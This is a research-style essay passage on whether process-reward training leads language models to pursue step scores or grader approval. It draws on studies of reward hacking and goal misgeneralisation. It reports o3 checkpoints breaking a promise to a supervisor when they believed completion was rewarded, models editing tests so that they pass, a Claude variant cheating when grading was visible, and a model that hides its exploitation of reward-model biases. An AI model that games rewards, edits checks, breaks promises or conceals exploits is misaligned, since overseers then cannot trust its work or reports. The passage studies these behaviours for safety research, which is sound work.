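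Small models can also learn to reason by imitating a stronger model, without either kind of reward. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards for more than 10,000 steps and another on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The first scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and the second 72.6%. When a stronger model already exists, training on its solutions may therefore be a better use of compute than using either kind of reward.

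Many of the reported gains are also small enough to be chance. With one attempt at each of a year's 30 AIME problems and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 points. Xu and colleagues report that their smaller model improved from 33.3% to 40.0% on AIME 2025, a difference of two problems. Larger test sets reduce this noise but not the variation between training runs, which can end at different accuracies even with the same reward. Kim and Yun give standard deviations of up to 1 point, about the size of their average gain, but do not say that these come from separate training runs. Researchers have to repeat the whole training run several times with each reward to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

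## Whether a trained model comes to pursue the step score itself

A step reward can change both which policy earns the most reward and what the trained model aims at. The reward and the task alone determine the best policy, but the model's aim depends on what the network has learned and shows in how the model behaves when circumstances change. A model aims at the step score if it would write different steps when it believed they would score higher.

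### The same remark under two rewards

Suppose a PRM gives 0.98 to a harmless remark in the pencil problem, such as "This agrees with the question." The trainer uses exact shaping, so the remark earns no reward overall. The model writes four answers, two right and two wrong, and the remark appears in both right answers and one wrong one. GRPO gives right answers +1 and wrong ones −1, so the three copies of the remark get +1, +1 and −1. The remark therefore becomes more common, as it would have with the outcome reward alone.

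More generally, consider an idealised update that changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage $A$, with learning rate $\epsilon$. The average of any trait $z$ then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[A z] = \epsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, z)$$

because the advantages average zero. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the example, the covariance is 0.25, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the share of answers with the remark from 75% to 77.5%. A trait that accompanies success spreads whether or not it contributes to success.

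*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but the actions also had a trait correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, but it could not spread if no action displayed it. The changes in how common the trait was closely matched the Price equation.

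The scores of a good PRM correlate with success, so steps with high potential should also become more common under exact shaping. The network may then produce such steps on tasks where they are useless, which policy invariance does not prevent.

Suppose the trainer adds up the raw scores instead. Each copy of the remark adds 0.98, so the best policy writes as many copies as it can. Training pushes the model towards this policy, but each update only makes certain words more likely after certain prefixes, so the model could learn to pad every solution without representing the scorer at all. A change in the best policy therefore doesn't show that the model aims at the score. The model could also develop a lasting preference for high-scoring steps even if the best policy stayed the same.

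### A habit or a goal

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward reinforces behaviour and need not become the model's goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite him for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing the concept of reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post about a toy model of training, gives the extreme example of a look-up table that lists a good action for every training environment.

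This argument applies well to step rewards. The score enters training only as a weight on the gradient, and the model normally never sees it. Many of the exploits were also crude enough to be habits. The model that Tiwari and colleagues trained on minimum scores answered every problem with the same sentence, which requires no knowledge of the scorer. Højmark and colleagues give a similar example from programming in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work. A model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests may be hacking its reward from a narrow habit, without reasoning about reward.

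But Langosco, Koch and colleagues argued in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that training can also produce a model that competently pursues something correlated with the reward. In their best-known example, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always stood at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Such an agent can cross levels it has never seen, so it has learned more than a list of moves, but it applies this skill to the wrong goal.

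The reward in this example was correct, since only the coin earned anything, so exact shaping would not rule out such an error either. In mathematics, steps that look rigorous usually help to reach the right answer. Training on problems where the two coincide cannot distinguish a model that pursues correct answers from one that pursues steps that look rigorous. The second model might write a convincing but false argument when it cannot solve a problem.

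The fluent, wrong solutions that Tiwari and colleagues observed fit this description, but stylistic habits could produce them too. A better sign of a goal would be the model finding a new way to reach it when the usual one is blocked. In one PURE run, the model switched from literal repetition to paraphrase after the trainer stopped rewarding repetition. However, training continued throughout, so reinforcement may have replaced one habit with another.

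### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model could also aim at the grader's approval itself. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one published example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

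Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behaviour. They fine-tuned one copy on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, stating that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents covered users as well as the grader because the model might otherwise have inferred that users shared the grader's preference. They described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so that the model could not simply imitate behaviour it had read about.

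Let $a$ be the rate of a coding style in the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and $b$ the rate in the copy that learned that the grader prefers the opposite. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Using log-odds instead of plain rates keeps the measure sensitive when a style is very common or very rare. A positive gap means the model's choices agree with the grader's preference.

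The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding evaluations and three styles rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. The rise was therefore specific to the grader, though it was weak or uncertain on some evaluations.

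Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Documents say the grader rewards task completion |
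| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it learned from any documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. They made it much more honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A test of falsified reports showed a similar pattern.

The same method gave larger gaps for models that had learned to hack their rewards. Redwood Research trained two models on programming tasks, and both learned to edit the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood's training rewarded accepted solutions and did not supervise the process, so reward-seeking can grow without any step reward.

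The evidence from o3 is limited to one training run and mostly short programming tasks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks, but on the other three evaluations the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers had to refine the documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

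This makes a negative result hard to interpret. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo may be less reward-seeking than o3, or the documents may have been less effective.

A model may also pursue a grader's approval only when a task looks graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve grading. It misbehaved on alignment tests only when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. A model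 trained on step scores might pad its solutions to exam questions but not its answers in conversation.

### Why varied training could matter

Whether a trained model learns a habit or learns to seek reward may depend on how varied its training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier, simpler model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

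In this model, each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or relies on local skills that suit one environment. The expected reward in an environment is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

where $p$ is the probability of reward-seeking, $s$ the average reward when the model seeks reward and $l$ the average reward when it does not. If $p$ is a sigmoid function of a trainable parameter, the gradient for that parameter is $p(1-p)(s-l)$. Reward-seeking therefore spreads only while it earns more than the local skills, and it spreads slowly when it is rare. At $p = 0.001$, the push is about 250 times weaker than at $p = 0.5$, so the local skills may catch up first.

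If reward-seeking transfers fully between environments and local skills do not transfer at all, training in 100 environments reinforces reward-seeking 100 times and each local skill once. With enough environments, reward-seeking can overtake the local skills even if it starts out very unlikely. The post calls these assumptions strong and unrealistic, especially the division of attempts into two kinds and the simple addition of effects across environments. One reader also pointed out that arithmetic transfers widely without being a form of reward-seeking, so wide transfer alone does not identify a reward-seeker.

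This model gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that step rewards produce reward-seeking. A PRM scores every problem by similar criteria, so a strategy of working out what it rewards should transfer well. But a habit of adding harmless remarks transfers just as well. If each remark already earns 0.98 out of a possible 1, reasoning about the scorer can add at most 0.02 per step, so there is almost no training pressure towards it. An easily exploited PRM may therefore produce habits rather than reward-seeking.

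The pressure to pursue the step score itself could grow if the trainer keeps blocking exploits or updating the PRM. Each change reduces the reward for an old habit, while a model that can work out what the PRM currently scores highly keeps its advantage. No experiment described here tests whether better defences have this side effect.

### A test for step rewards

Højmark and colleagues did not vary the step reward. A direct test would train three groups of models on the same problems, with the same starting model, PRM and number of updates. One group would receive only outcome rewards, another would also receive summed step scores, and a third would receive differences between successive scores. The summed scores would need a low enough weight that accuracy does not collapse.

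The differenced reward needs two versions. One would use exact shaping, which gives the same expected gradient as outcome rewards, so any consistent difference between models trained with the two rewards would have to come from noise in training. The other would credit each step only with its own change in score, as Setlur and colleagues do, which can directly favour high-scoring steps.

After training, the researchers would remove the step reward and count harmless remarks on new problems. They could also continue training on outcomes alone, but if the remarks persisted, that would be weak evidence of a goal. If the remarks do not affect accuracy, their covariance with the outcome advantage is zero, so by the Price equation, training on outcomes would not select against them.

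Reversing what the models are told the scorer rewards would be more informative. One copy of each model would train on documents saying that the scorer rewards remarks and users want bare calculations, and another copy would train on documents saying the opposite. Separately, the researchers could forbid the usual remarks, without further training, and see whether the model finds other text that the PRM overrates. The table gives the expected results.

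| What the model has learned | When the scorer's apparent preference is reversed | When the usual remarks are forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A habit of writing remarks | Still writes them | Writes fewer, without a substitute |
| To pursue the look of rigour | Still writes them | Finds other text that looks rigorous |
| To pursue the score | Stops writing them | Finds other text that it expects to score well |

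The researchers would need several training runs for each reward and tests both with and without visible signs of grading. They would also need a model known to pursue a scorer's preferences. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model of this general kind, which exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so. The researchers could train a similar model to exploit the biases of the PRM in their experiment, then check whether the test detects that aim. If it did not, a negative result for the other models would be only weak evidence that they lack the aim.
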